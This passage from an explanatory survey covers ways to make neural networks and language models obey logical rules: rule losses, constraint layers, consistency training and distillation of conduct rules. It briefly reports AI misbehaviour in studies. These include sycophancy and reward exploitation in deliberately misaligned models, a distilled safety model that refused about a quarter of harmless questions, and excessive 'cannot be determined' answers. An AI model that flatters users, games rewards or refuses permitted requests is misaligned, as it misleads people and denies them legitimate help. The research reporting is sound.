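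The attacks with DL2 are weak because its loss has no slope once a comparison is true. The rule usually holds at the original image, so an attack that starts near it often has no direction to follow. With QLL, a lead of 3 has a loss of −3, so the attack can still try to reduce the lead. Training relies on the same attack, so training with DL2 misses many of the network's violations.

Verified rates on digits varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points for QLL and 21.6 for DL2. DL2's figures are consistent with one run at about 49% verified and four near zero. If so, its best run did about as well as an average QLL run. Marabou left 30.0% of the digit images undecided for QLL and 26.4% for DL2. On clothes, QLL's verified rate fell to 87.2% with p = 5, still far above DL2's. QLL also reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 96.1% on digits and from 87.4% to 84.4% on clothes.

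STL matched or nearly matched QLL on two of the rules that Flinkow and colleagues tested, although they write that QLL led substantially on every rule. One rule required the score of the true class to stay above a fixed threshold. On digits, QLL and STL both reached 93.4%, compared with 24.2% for DL2. The other rule, tested on photographs of dice, was that a network must not report two opposite faces as visible at once. QLL's best verified rate was 82.9% and STL's was 82.4%.

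The threshold rule is a single comparison with no "and", so DL2's poor result there must come from the missing slope below zero. DL2's "and" is a sum of losses. Like QLL's, it responds to both parts and allows regrouping, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. The form of "and" probably matters too, since STL has a slope below zero but reached 0% on the digit rule, which uses "and" to join comparisons with all the other classes. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects.

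A proof is also less useful if the rule it covers is weak. The threshold rule allows another class to get an even higher score, so a network can satisfy the rule and still misread the digit.

All these networks were very small, with two convolutional layers of four and eight filters. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing across the experiments, compared with less than four for training. The proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of a random sample of test images, so they don't guarantee anything about a new photograph. Flinkow and colleagues also have no formula that turns a low rule loss into a proof, so they still need the solver.

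### A layer that gives forbidden outputs zero probability

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, put the rule into the network's last layer instead. For an input x, the layer computes the probability of each possible output y as

p(y) = q(y) × c(x, y) / Z

Here q(y) is the probability the network would give output y without the rule, and c(x, y) is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of q × c over all outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

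Take the network that gave "shark" a probability of 0.9 and "fish" 0.3. If the two are independent, the layer does the following:

| Output | q | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| shark and fish | 0.27 | 1 | 0.73 |
| shark, not fish | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| fish, not shark | 0.03 | 1 | 0.08 |
| neither | 0.07 | 1 | 0.19 |

Z is 0.37. The network gave the highest probability to a forbidden answer, whereas the layer gives it to "shark and fish". The zero in the second row stays zero for any weights and any input.

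This is the same calculation that produces the teacher of Hu and colleagues for a hard rule. The difference is that the layer stays in the network for good and training goes through it. For a correct label y, the two approaches have these losses, with a rule weight of 1 for semantic loss:

layer: −ln(q(y)/Z) = −ln q(y) + ln Z

label loss plus semantic loss: −ln q(y) − ln Z

Z is the network's own probability of satisfying the rule, and semantic loss pushes it up. The Z term has the opposite sign in the layer's loss, which depends only on how the correct answer compares with the other permitted answers. Training with the layer therefore doesn't directly encourage the underlying network to learn the rule, and removing the layer could bring the violations back. Something similar happened with the 2016 sentiment network that trained directly on its projected output.

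Because the layer stays in place, it can also express the even split between two answers, which independent outputs alone cannot. To represent more complicated dependencies between outputs, Ahmed and colleagues let q be a circuit. A second circuit computes c, and the layer multiplies the two. As with semantic loss, the running time is proportional to the size of the circuit.

Earlier output layers that guarantee the rules hold were more limited. In Ahmed and colleagues' comparison, MultiplexNet accepts general logical formulas but becomes too slow for moderately complex ones, while CCN is fast but accepts only certain kinds of rules.

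### Which rules each method can take, and at what cost

A semantic probabilistic layer needs a logical formula about yes-or-no outputs. The formula can also include discrete facts about the input, such as which streets are missing from a map. Because the layer handles one input at a time, it can't enforce robustness, which compares the outputs for an image with those for all its neighbours, or the rule that a higher price lowers sales. A rule penalty can express both, and a solver can then check them if the network is small enough. Flinkow and colleagues mention newer layers that extend the guarantee to some constraints on real numbers.

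The layer has a clear advantage when a rule concerns only the outputs. Another of the dice rules required the network to report exactly one face from each opposite pair. With QLL, Marabou verified this rule for only 14.7% of the test photographs. Of the 64 possible combinations of faces, 8 satisfy the rule, so a layer could enforce it on every photograph without a solver, though the layer could still pick the wrong faces.

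A solver works after training and doesn't slow the network's predictions, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the size of the network. The output layer can sit on top of a large pretrained network, but it adds computation to every prediction, and the amount depends on the circuit. Bortolotti and colleagues compiled a circuit for one rule with 129,648 clauses, but they dropped other problems from a separate collection because the circuits would have been too large.

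### Rules written by language models

Someone still has to write the formula, and Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models can do it from a plain-English description and a list of the output variables. They used 18 tasks, including driving scenes, chest X-rays, Sudoku and the sushi rankings. The language model wrote a short program or a logical formula, and software converted this into a circuit. If the output had a syntax error, the model received the error message and could try to correct it.

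An example of theirs shows how easily a formula can miss its purpose. They describe a rule that a car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear, and they write it as "if green and clear, then forward". This formula forbids waiting at a green light on a clear road, but permits driving through a red light. A designer who cares about safety would probably want the reverse, "forward only if green and clear". Measured against that intention, a formula can go wrong in three ways:

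| Formula | Outputs permitted (of 8) | Wrongly permitted | Wrongly forbidden | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward only if green and clear | 5 | 0 | 0 | equal |
| forward exactly when green and clear | 4 | 0 | 1 | too strict |
| forward only if green | 6 | 1 | 0 | too permissive |
| if green and clear, then forward | 7 | 3 | 1 | both errors |

GPT-OSS-120B was the best of the eleven language models on these tasks. When it had detailed descriptions and wrote its rules as Python code with a constraint library, it produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of the formulas permitted exactly the right outputs. Two smaller models, Olmo 3 32B and Qwen3-8B, failed to produce a usable result on six and seven tasks respectively. Some of their formulas were contradictory, which leaves the layer with no permitted output.

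The models did worse with less detailed descriptions, and only about half of the usable formulas were correct. For addition, the detailed description stated that each digit must have exactly one value, while the shorter one mentioned only the sum. All the models tested were open-weight, the largest with 117 billion parameters, so stronger models may make fewer mistakes.

### What the penalty and the layer achieved

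Bortolotti and colleagues used each formula both in a layer and as a semantic loss penalty. The table shows results with formulas written by people. Each cell gives the satisfaction rate, then the F1 score for the individual outputs.

| Task (%) | No rule | Penalty | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi rankings | 6 / 16 | 88 / 18 | 100 / 29 |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | 11 / 74 | 23 / 85 | 100 / 79 |
| Kand-Logic (shapes and colours) | 19 / 72 | 21 / 72 | 100 / 70 |
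| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 63 / 52 | 70 / 53 | 100 / 35 |
| Warcraft paths | 86 / 78 | 91 / 77 | 100 / 87 |

The penalty worked very well for the rankings but hardly at all for Kand-Logic, where satisfaction reached only 21% to 22%, including the run with a language model's formula. On Sudoku, satisfaction ranged from 23% to 42%. All the Sudoku formulas permitted the same outputs and therefore had the same semantic loss, so the range must come from something else, such as chance or network size. The rule weight was 1 throughout, and a larger weight might have raised the low rates.

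The layer always satisfied the rule, but this didn't always improve the answers. On CIFAR-100, where the rule is that each photograph belongs to exactly one of 100 classes, F1 fell from 52% to 35%. Without the layer, the network could leave a photograph unlabelled when its confidence was low, but the layer always outputs a class, which cut precision from 66% to 32%. These forced answers don't fully explain the lower F1, because the share of true classes found also fell, from 45% to 41%.

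The layer usually did about as well with formulas written by language models as with formulas written by people. But F1 sometimes fell by up to 9 points even when the formula permitted exactly the same outputs. In this version of the layer, the network sets weights inside the compiled circuit, so writing the same rule differently may make the network harder to train. With the vaguer descriptions, a correct Sudoku formula from Qwen3-8B lowered F1 from 79% to 30%.

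### When the formula is wrong

A formula that is too strict harms the two methods in different ways. On a version of Kand-Logic with fewer shapes, Qwen3-8B wrote a formula that permitted only 2% of the valid outputs. The layer gave the other 98% a probability of zero, so no amount of training could make the network predict them.

As a penalty, the same formula reduced satisfaction of the *true* rule from 66% to 42%. The labels and the penalty were pulling in opposite directions. Suppose a label says that an output is true and the formula says it must be false. If the network gives "true" a probability of a, its loss is

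−ln a − λ ln(1 − a)

This is lowest at a = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the network settles at 0.5, which matches neither the label nor the formula. When that happens to several outputs at once, their combination may well break the true rule too.

The next table covers this case and three formulas from the vaguer descriptions. ROAD-R is a set of driving videos with 243 requirements on 41 outputs. Each cell again gives satisfaction of the true rule, then F1.

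| Formula (%) | No rule | Wrong formula as penalty | Wrong formula in layer | Human formula in layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, too strict | 66 / 79 | 42 / 75 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 81 |
| Chest X-rays, both errors | 91 / 57 | 2 / 48 | 65 / 0 | 100 / 54 |
| ROAD-R, both errors | 65 / 27 | 38 / 25 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 31 |
| CIFAR-10, too permissive | 94 / 87 | 97 / 86 | 100 / 80 | 100 / 87 |

On ROAD-R, the layer's outputs always satisfied its formula but never met the true requirements, which the network without any rule met on 65% of the test examples. The X-ray formula allowed the right number of outputs but not the right ones, and the layer's F1 fell to zero.

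Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the penalty tolerates imperfect formulas better than the layer. That is true of F1 for all four formulas, but not of satisfaction, which was higher with the layer in every case except ROAD-R.

Formulas that were too permissive did little harm. The one for CIFAR-10 allowed about 19 times too many outputs, yet every test prediction satisfied the true rule, and F1 was about as high as with a language model's formula that was equivalent to the true rule. A correct formula guarantees that every prediction satisfies the rule, but this layer would have allowed violations, and the network avoided them only because it had learned to from the labels.

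Even a correct formula offers no protection if the network has confused pedestrians with red lights.

Bortolotti and colleagues point out that people can read and correct a generated formula, though this is hardly practical for one with thousands of clauses. They checked their own formulas by writing a separate program for each rule and, where there were at most 20 variables, comparing the program with the formula on every possible output. An easier check is to run the formula on the training labels. The strict formula for shapes would have failed this check because it ruled out most of those labels. The check can't detect a formula whose only fault is permitting too much, since every correct label satisfies it.

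## A language model trained to keep its stated facts consistent

Language models often contradict themselves on simple facts. Meta's Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, fine-tuned a small language model with semantic loss so that its answers would obey rules such as "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal". In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025), they extended the method, called LoCo-LM, to larger models and to rules about negation. Training worked well for the rules it included, but a model trained only on if-then rules gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time.

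### From yes-or-no answers to a loss

Given a question such as "Is a daffodil a flower?", the model assigns a probability p to "yes" as the next word, and the method treats 1 − p as the probability of "no". Suppose the rule is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.4 for "a daffodil is mortal".

| Flower | Mortal | Probability | Rule |
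|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.32 | satisfied |
| yes | no | 0.48 | broken |
| no | yes | 0.08 | satisfied |
| no | no | 0.12 | satisfied |

The rule holds with probability 0.52, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.52, or 0.65. Training could reduce this loss by lowering the probability of "flower", which would satisfy the rule vacuously, so Calanzone and colleagues add the known fact that a daffodil is a flower. That leaves only the first row, so the loss becomes −ln 0.32, or 1.14.

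This loss equals the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the label "yes" on both statements, since −ln 0.32 = −ln 0.8 − ln 0.4, so the rule in effect supplies a label for the second statement. If the first statement is known to be false, as in "a computer is a bird", the probabilities of the permitted rows add up to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability that the first statement is true. The loss then doesn't train the model on the second statement.

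### Correcting the answers afterwards

The main competitor was ConCoRD, from Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. It leaves the language model unchanged and corrects its answers as a batch. A second model predicts whether one answer implies or contradicts another, and a solver searches for the set of answers that best fits both models' predictions. ConCoRD builds on *BeliefBank* (2021), which stored a model's answers in a memory and used a solver to flip answers, such as "a swallow is a fish", that clashed with the rest.

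Suppose a model gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "a sparrow has feet" 0.4, and the second model is 95% sure that the first implies the second. Each "yes" multiplies the score by its odds, 9 and 0.67, and breaking the implication multiplies it by 0.05. Two yeses score 6, "bird" without "feet" scores 0.45, "feet" without "bird" scores 0.67, and two noes score 1. The solver therefore changes the answer about feet to "yes". (The full method also has a setting for how much to trust each model.)

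### Why ordinary fine-tuning drifted towards "false"

The first experiments used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, and the facts and rules from BeliefBank. The training set had 1,072 facts about seven things: an albatross, an adder, an ant, an ape, a cypress, a daffodil and a computer. The test set had 12,636 facts about 85 other animals and plants.

Calanzone and colleagues split the training facts into 796 that appear in the "if" part of some rule and 276 that appear only in a "then" part. Training on the first group tests whether the model can infer the second from the rules. Other runs used a random share of all 1,072 facts. Each cell below gives the F1 score for finding the true facts, then the satisfaction rate on the test set.

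| Training facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| The 796 "if" facts | 0.03 / 0.72 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Random 5% (about 54) | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.92 |
| Random 10% (about 107) | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.93 |
| Random 75% (804) | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.98 |

Macaw without fine-tuning scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two measures, and adding ConCoRD raised both scores to 0.91. LoCo-LM did better than ConCoRD and took about a third less time to answer the questions. However, LoCo-LM had trained on 796 labelled facts, whereas ConCoRD used the labelled facts only to tune two settings.

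The satisfaction rate counts only rules whose "if" part the model calls true, which excludes rules that are satisfied vacuously. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 796 facts nearly produced a model that answers "false" to everything. That answer is correct for about 90% of the facts, such as "an albatross is a flower". The labels also contained nothing about the "then" facts.

The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the random 75% contained almost the same number of facts and led to an F1 of 0.97. The model now saw "then" facts directly, which Calanzone and colleagues describe as a way to "cheat" because the model can memorise the answers without using the rules. Seeing these facts also explains why semantic loss no longer had an advantage in rule satisfaction. If the rules are correct, a model that gets every fact right also satisfies every rule.

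### Adding negation

The 2025 experiments used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One version of Llama 2 was trained on the rule that a statement and its negation must get opposite answers, another on if-then rules with known facts, and a third on both. The third version's combined rule covers the "if" part, the "then" part and the negation of each. When the "if" part is known to be true, the rule allows only one combination of answers. When it is known to be false, the "then" part can be true or false, but its negation must get the opposite answer.

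Reverse rules in the table have the form "if it is not an animal, it is not a bird". They are logically equivalent to the original rules, but a model has to handle "not" to follow them. All figures are averages over several ways of asking the questions.

| Model | F1 on facts | If-then rules satisfied | Reverse rules satisfied | Negation rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
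| with step-by-step prompts | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| with ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| trained on negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| trained on if-then rules | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| trained on both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| trained on both | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

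The model trained on if-then rules got almost all the facts right but apparently ignored the word "not". Training on both kinds of rules mostly fixed this but lowered scores by about 23 points on each of the two measures where the if-then model had done best. The resulting model still broke roughly one rule in five. Calanzone and colleagues say the training did not harm fluency, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52 to 62 for Llama 2.

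Ordinary fine-tuning scored surprisingly low. This model had labels for all the training facts, including the "then" facts, yet it did worse than the untrained model on three of the four measures. The form of the if-then loss can't by itself explain the gap between the two training methods, because it is also a cross-entropy loss whenever the first fact is known. A likelier reason is that the 1,072 facts produce 14,005 specific rules, which give the model trained on them many more training steps and a different mix of true and false answers.

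### New entities, new wordings and new rules

The gains carried over fairly well to the 85 new entities. For Llama 2 trained on both kinds of rules, F1 fell from 0.86 on the training entities to 0.75 on the new ones, and the satisfaction rate for negation fell from 0.85 to 0.82. But most of the new entities resemble one of the seven training entities, and Calanzone and colleagues think this similarity made the transfer possible.

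They also trained a model on facts about six general categories, including dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 subcategories. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and satisfaction of if-then rules from 0.63 to 0.80, while satisfaction of reverse rules fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The test covered only properties that a subcategory shares with its general category, so it didn't show whether the model would wrongly apply a rule to exceptions.

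Consistency fell further when the answer wording changed. The researchers asked for answers in four forms: "true" or "false", "yes" or "no", "correct" or "incorrect", and "right" or "wrong". Training apparently used only the first two. The model trained on negation satisfied that rule 92% and 100% of the time with these two forms, but 1% and 0% of the time with the others. With the other forms, it also scored 1.00 on the reverse rules and 0.00 on the facts. A model that never called anything true would get the same scores, so this is another case of vacuous satisfaction. The model trained on both kinds of rules varied much less across the four forms, satisfying the negation rule between 76% and 91% of the time.

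The last test used EntailmentBank, a collection of short scientific arguments. For example, one argument concludes that "the ice undergoes a phase change" because "melting is a kind of phase change" and "the ice melts". The model trained on if-then rules satisfied 98% of these implications, however many steps the argument had. The untrained model's rate fell from 87% for one-step arguments to 63% for five-step arguments.

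That result shows very little, because every statement in the test is true and a model can satisfy all the implications by always answering "yes". The model trained on if-then rules answered "yes" to 97% of the statements and never answered "no". The model trained on both rules answered "yes" to 79% of the statements when the choice was "yes" or "no", but "true" to only 33% of the same statements when the choice was "true" or "false".

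### Consistent but wrong

A model that labels "an albatross is a bird" false and "an albatross is not a bird" true satisfies the negation rule, but both answers are wrong. A faulty rule can also produce false answers. Calanzone and colleagues illustrate their method with the rule that birds can fly, and the test entities include a penguin. To follow this rule, a model has to label either "a penguin can fly" true or "a penguin is a bird" false.

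Making answers more consistent can make them less accurate, even when the rules are correct. When Mitchell and colleagues gave ConCoRD the true rules in place of the second model's guesses, Macaw-Large's satisfaction rate rose from 0.920 to 0.934, but its F1 fell from 0.914 to 0.862. When two answers conflict, the rule doesn't show which is wrong, so the solver may flip the correct one.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied a related kind of consistency by asking ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something and then judge or solve it. In one test, each model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the new question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 on this test and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

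The researchers then compared the models' consistency with their errors on medical cases, using a set of mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjustment for benchmark accuracy. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes mistakes, but the result is a reason not to choose a medical model based on its consistency.

### Why free text is harder

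A rule about two yes-or-no answers involves four possible combinations, but a text of 20 words or word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10^94. Circuits don't make this number manageable, because a language model's outputs depend on one another. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) point out in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* that for such models, computing even the probability of one particular word at one position is #P-hard.

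Their approximation looks only at the neighbourhood of one output:

1. Let the model generate an output.
2. At each position, try every alternative while keeping the rest of the output fixed, and compute how probable each alternative is.
3. Treat these probabilities as independent and compute the semantic loss from them with a circuit.

Suppose a model has two yes-or-no outputs and the rule is that exactly one is true. The model gives each permitted combination a probability of 0.4 and each forbidden one 0.1, so the rule holds with probability 0.8. If the model generates "true, false", the first output is true with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 given the second, and the second is false with probability 0.8 given the first. Treating these as independent gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The same calculation for a forbidden combination gives 0.32, and the average over many generated combinations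 is about 0.61. This is below the correct value of 0.8, but closer to it than the 0.5 from ignoring the link between the outputs altogether.

On 9-by-9 Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, a small sequential network solved 28.2% when trained with this loss, up from 22.4% without it. When the task was to find paths across a 12-by-12 map, the loss raised the share of valid outputs from 76.6% to 79.0% and the share of shortest paths from 62% to 66%.

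The researchers also applied the loss to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a rule against a list of offensive words. They used an automatic classifier to measure how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. The rate was 34.1% for GPT-2, 14.1% after fine-tuning on its own non-toxic text, and 9.8% when they added the rule. So a rule about single words also reduced toxicity as measured by a separate classifier.

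The approximation covers only a small part of what the model might write. Its entropy was 35 bits, compared with about 81 bits for GPT-2's own distribution. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of approximation around a sentence.

### Consistency in newer models

Newer models are far more accurate than Llama 2, but they still contradict themselves. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tested several of these models in April 2026 on 350 logic questions, each with four reformulations. One reformulation was the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

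| Correct (%) | Original question | All five versions | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| with high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| with high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
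| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

The second column somewhat overstates the problem, because five correct answers are harder to get than one. A model that made random errors on 3% of questions would get all five right only 86% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini made many more errors on the contrapositive than on a simple change to the passive voice, which is clearer evidence of the problem.

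More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's share of fully correct sets from 50% to 94% on nested negations, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", where the model wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. These errors reflect excessive caution more than contradiction. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem with related questions about one set of premises, where each answer can look reasonable but the answers can't all be true.

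Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, instead measure the probability that a rule holds, using the same calculation as semantic loss. They correct it for chance:

score = (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

P₀ is the share of all true-or-false combinations that satisfy the rule. It is 3/4 for "if A then B", so the 0.52 in the daffodil example is worse than chance and scores −0.92. The pretrained models tested did poorly on negation, mutually exclusive statements and paraphrases, and larger models satisfied some rules less often than smaller ones did.

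### Should consistency be a general training goal?

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models should be trained to be consistent across responses. Standard training scores each response separately, so it can miss failures that only show up across several responses, such as sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. They propose scoring groups of related responses with a consistency function, which could be a logical rule or another language model's judgement.

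The proposal describes three ways to train a model for consistency. The first treats consistency as a hard requirement, in practice by discarding inconsistent responses as the model generates them. The second adds a weighted penalty or reward. The third is posterior regularization, which Hu and colleagues used to build their teacher. With language models, this usually means generating responses, filtering out the inconsistent ones, and training the model on the rest. The proposal also covers models' statements about themselves. For example, a model that reports 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time.

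Pres and colleagues rely on earlier studies and report no new experiments. They acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by giving vague or overcautious answers, so they recommend keeping an ordinary training objective alongside the consistency objective. They also leave open how much training for consistency would reduce performance on tasks that need flexibility.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which they cite, applied consistency training to models deliberately taught to misbehave. The training reduced some unstable faults, such as exploiting flaws in the reward, but strengthened sycophancy, which was already a coherent pattern of behaviour. The study recommends removing such patterns before consistency training and testing the model for them again afterwards.

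## Language models trained to follow written rules of conduct

Companies want their chat models to follow rules such as "do not help with crimes" and "do not lecture the user". These rules apply to whole free-text answers, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all the permitted ones, so developers often use reinforcement learning instead. The model generates answers, a scoring function gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the target distribution in a common form of this training has the same formula as the 2016 teacher.

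### From a reward to a teacher

Let p be the model before training, q the model afterwards, and R(y) the reward for answer y. If training maximised only the average reward, the best model would always give the single highest-scoring answer, even with a perfect reward. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from p:

maximise E_q[R] − β · KL(q‖p)

Writing both terms as one sum gives

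−β · Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / ( p(y) · exp(R(y)/β) ) )

As in the derivation of the 2016 teacher, the best q matches the expression in the denominator, rescaled to sum to 1:

q(y) = p(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z does the rescaling. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of this proof. If β is 1 and the reward is −Σ Cλ(1 − r), which is zero for an answer that satisfies every rule and falls with each violation, the optimum is the teacher of Hu and colleagues.

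Suppose 5% of a model's answers break a rule, the penalty for breaking it is 3 units of reward, and β is 1. The optimal model multiplies the probability of each violation by e⁻³, or about 0.05, which leaves violations with a weight of 0.0025 against 0.95 for the other answers. After rescaling, 0.26% of answers still break the rule, or 2,600 per million. Halving β reduces the share to 0.013%. With β at 1, a penalty of about 10.9 units would reduce violations to one per million answers, but no finite penalty would eliminate them.

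There are two differences from the 2016 method. Hu and colleagues rebuilt the teacher from the current student at every step, whereas here p is the frozen starting model, so the target stays fixed. The training also reverses the KL divergence. Distillation in 2016 minimised KL(teacher‖student), while reinforcement learning with this penalty minimises KL(student‖teacher). The order matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly, as with these two students:

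| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good answer | 0.499 | 0.40 | 0.970 |
| Second good answer | 0.499 | 0.40 | 0.028 |
| Forbidden answer | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| KL(teacher‖student) | – | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| KL(student‖teacher) | – | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The 2016 order favours student A, which gives both good answers but also gives the forbidden one with a probability of 20%. The reverse order favours student B, which rarely breaks the rule but has nearly stopped giving one of the two good answers.

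### Rules about a whole body of text

Some rules apply to a model's output as a whole. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) worked with a version of the language model GPT-2 that wrote short biographies, 7.4% of them about women, and aimed to raise that share to 50%. No single biography can break this rule, so a reward for each text doesn't express it directly.

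They build a teacher with the projection that Ganchev and colleagues used for the verb rule, and estimate its exponential factor from sampled texts. Raising the share of biographies that are about women from 7.4% to 50% takes a factor of about 12.5.

The resulting teacher can give the relative weight of any finished text, but it can't write one. A student therefore has to learn to imitate it:

1. Generate texts with a sampling model, at first the original GPT-2.
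2. Weight each text by the ratio of its teacher weight to its probability under the sampling model.
3. Raise the student's probability for each text in proportion to that ratio.
4. When the student is closer to the teacher than the sampling model is, use the student as the new sampling model.

The method can combine a hard rule for every text with a target for the output as a whole, for example that all biographies are about athletes and half are about women.

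| Rule for every text | On topic before (%) | On topic after (%) | Women before (%) | Women after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 7.4 | 36.7 |
| sports | 17.5 | 92.9 | 7.4 | 31.9 |
| art | 11.4 | 88.6 | 7.4 | 36.6 |
| business | 10.1 | 82.4 | 7.4 | 37.7 |
| science | 1.2 | 74.7 | 7.4 | 28.8 |

The student moved a long way towards every target but reached none. The rarer a topic was at the start, the further the student fell short of 100%. Some of the shortfall may come from the teacher, because Khalifa and colleagues stopped their search once the squared error was below 0.01, which lets the teacher miss a single target by up to 10 percentage points.

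They also tested reinforcement learning on simpler rules, such as requiring a text to be very positive. One version rewarded texts with a high weight under the teacher, and all 10,000 of its samples were the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting local journalism. Another version used the KL penalty, but two sentences still made up about 80% of its samples. The optimal model under this penalty is guaranteed to produce varied text, but training may end far from that optimum.

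### Taking the rule out of the prompt

A language model can also serve as a teacher when a rule is written into its prompt. In 2023, Yang and colleagues used such a teacher to train a student model to follow the rule without having it in the prompt.

The safety rule required a 13-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful questions disguised as role-play while still answering harmless ones. The table shows results after training on 64 examples, averaged over five runs.

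| Model | Rule in prompt at test | Harmful questions refused (%) | Harmless questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 2.0 | 97.0 |
| Original | yes | 47.0 | 95.0 |
| Fine-tuned with the rule in the prompt (teacher) | yes | 98.0 | 73.8 |
| The same model | no | 51.4 | 77.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the answers alone | no | 81.8 | 70.2 |
| Distilled student | no | 91.0 | 73.8 |

The student kept about 93% of the teacher's gain in refusals, a far larger share than the 2016 students kept of their teachers' gains. It also learned from the teacher to wrongly leave about a quarter of the harmless questions unanswered. The fourth row shows why distillation was useful. The model fine-tuned with the rule always in its input learned to follow the rule mainly when it was there.

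On the made-up arithmetic operation, Yang and colleagues found that a student trained on 32 examples got 28.2% of answers right when it matched only the teacher's final probabilities, and 97.4% when it also matched the teacher's internal layers.

### Learning from the student's own answers

In that experiment, the student learned from answers the teacher had written, which is called off-policy distillation. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes a weakness of this method. Suppose someone asks how to break into a car, and the student begins with "Sure, first you". The teacher always refuses from the first word, so its answers contain no example of how to recover from this opening. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer. The teacher, with the rule in its prompt, then computes probabilities for the next word at each position in that answer, and training moves the student's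 probabilities towards the teacher's.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method relies on a model being better at judging a continuation than at producing one unaided. A rule in the prompt can give the teacher that advantage even when teacher and student have the same weights.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of distillation in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. They used detailed prompts for answering medical questions and for a safety task, classifying posts for hateful or offensive content. The figures are accuracies on 500 test questions.

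| Model and task (%) | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

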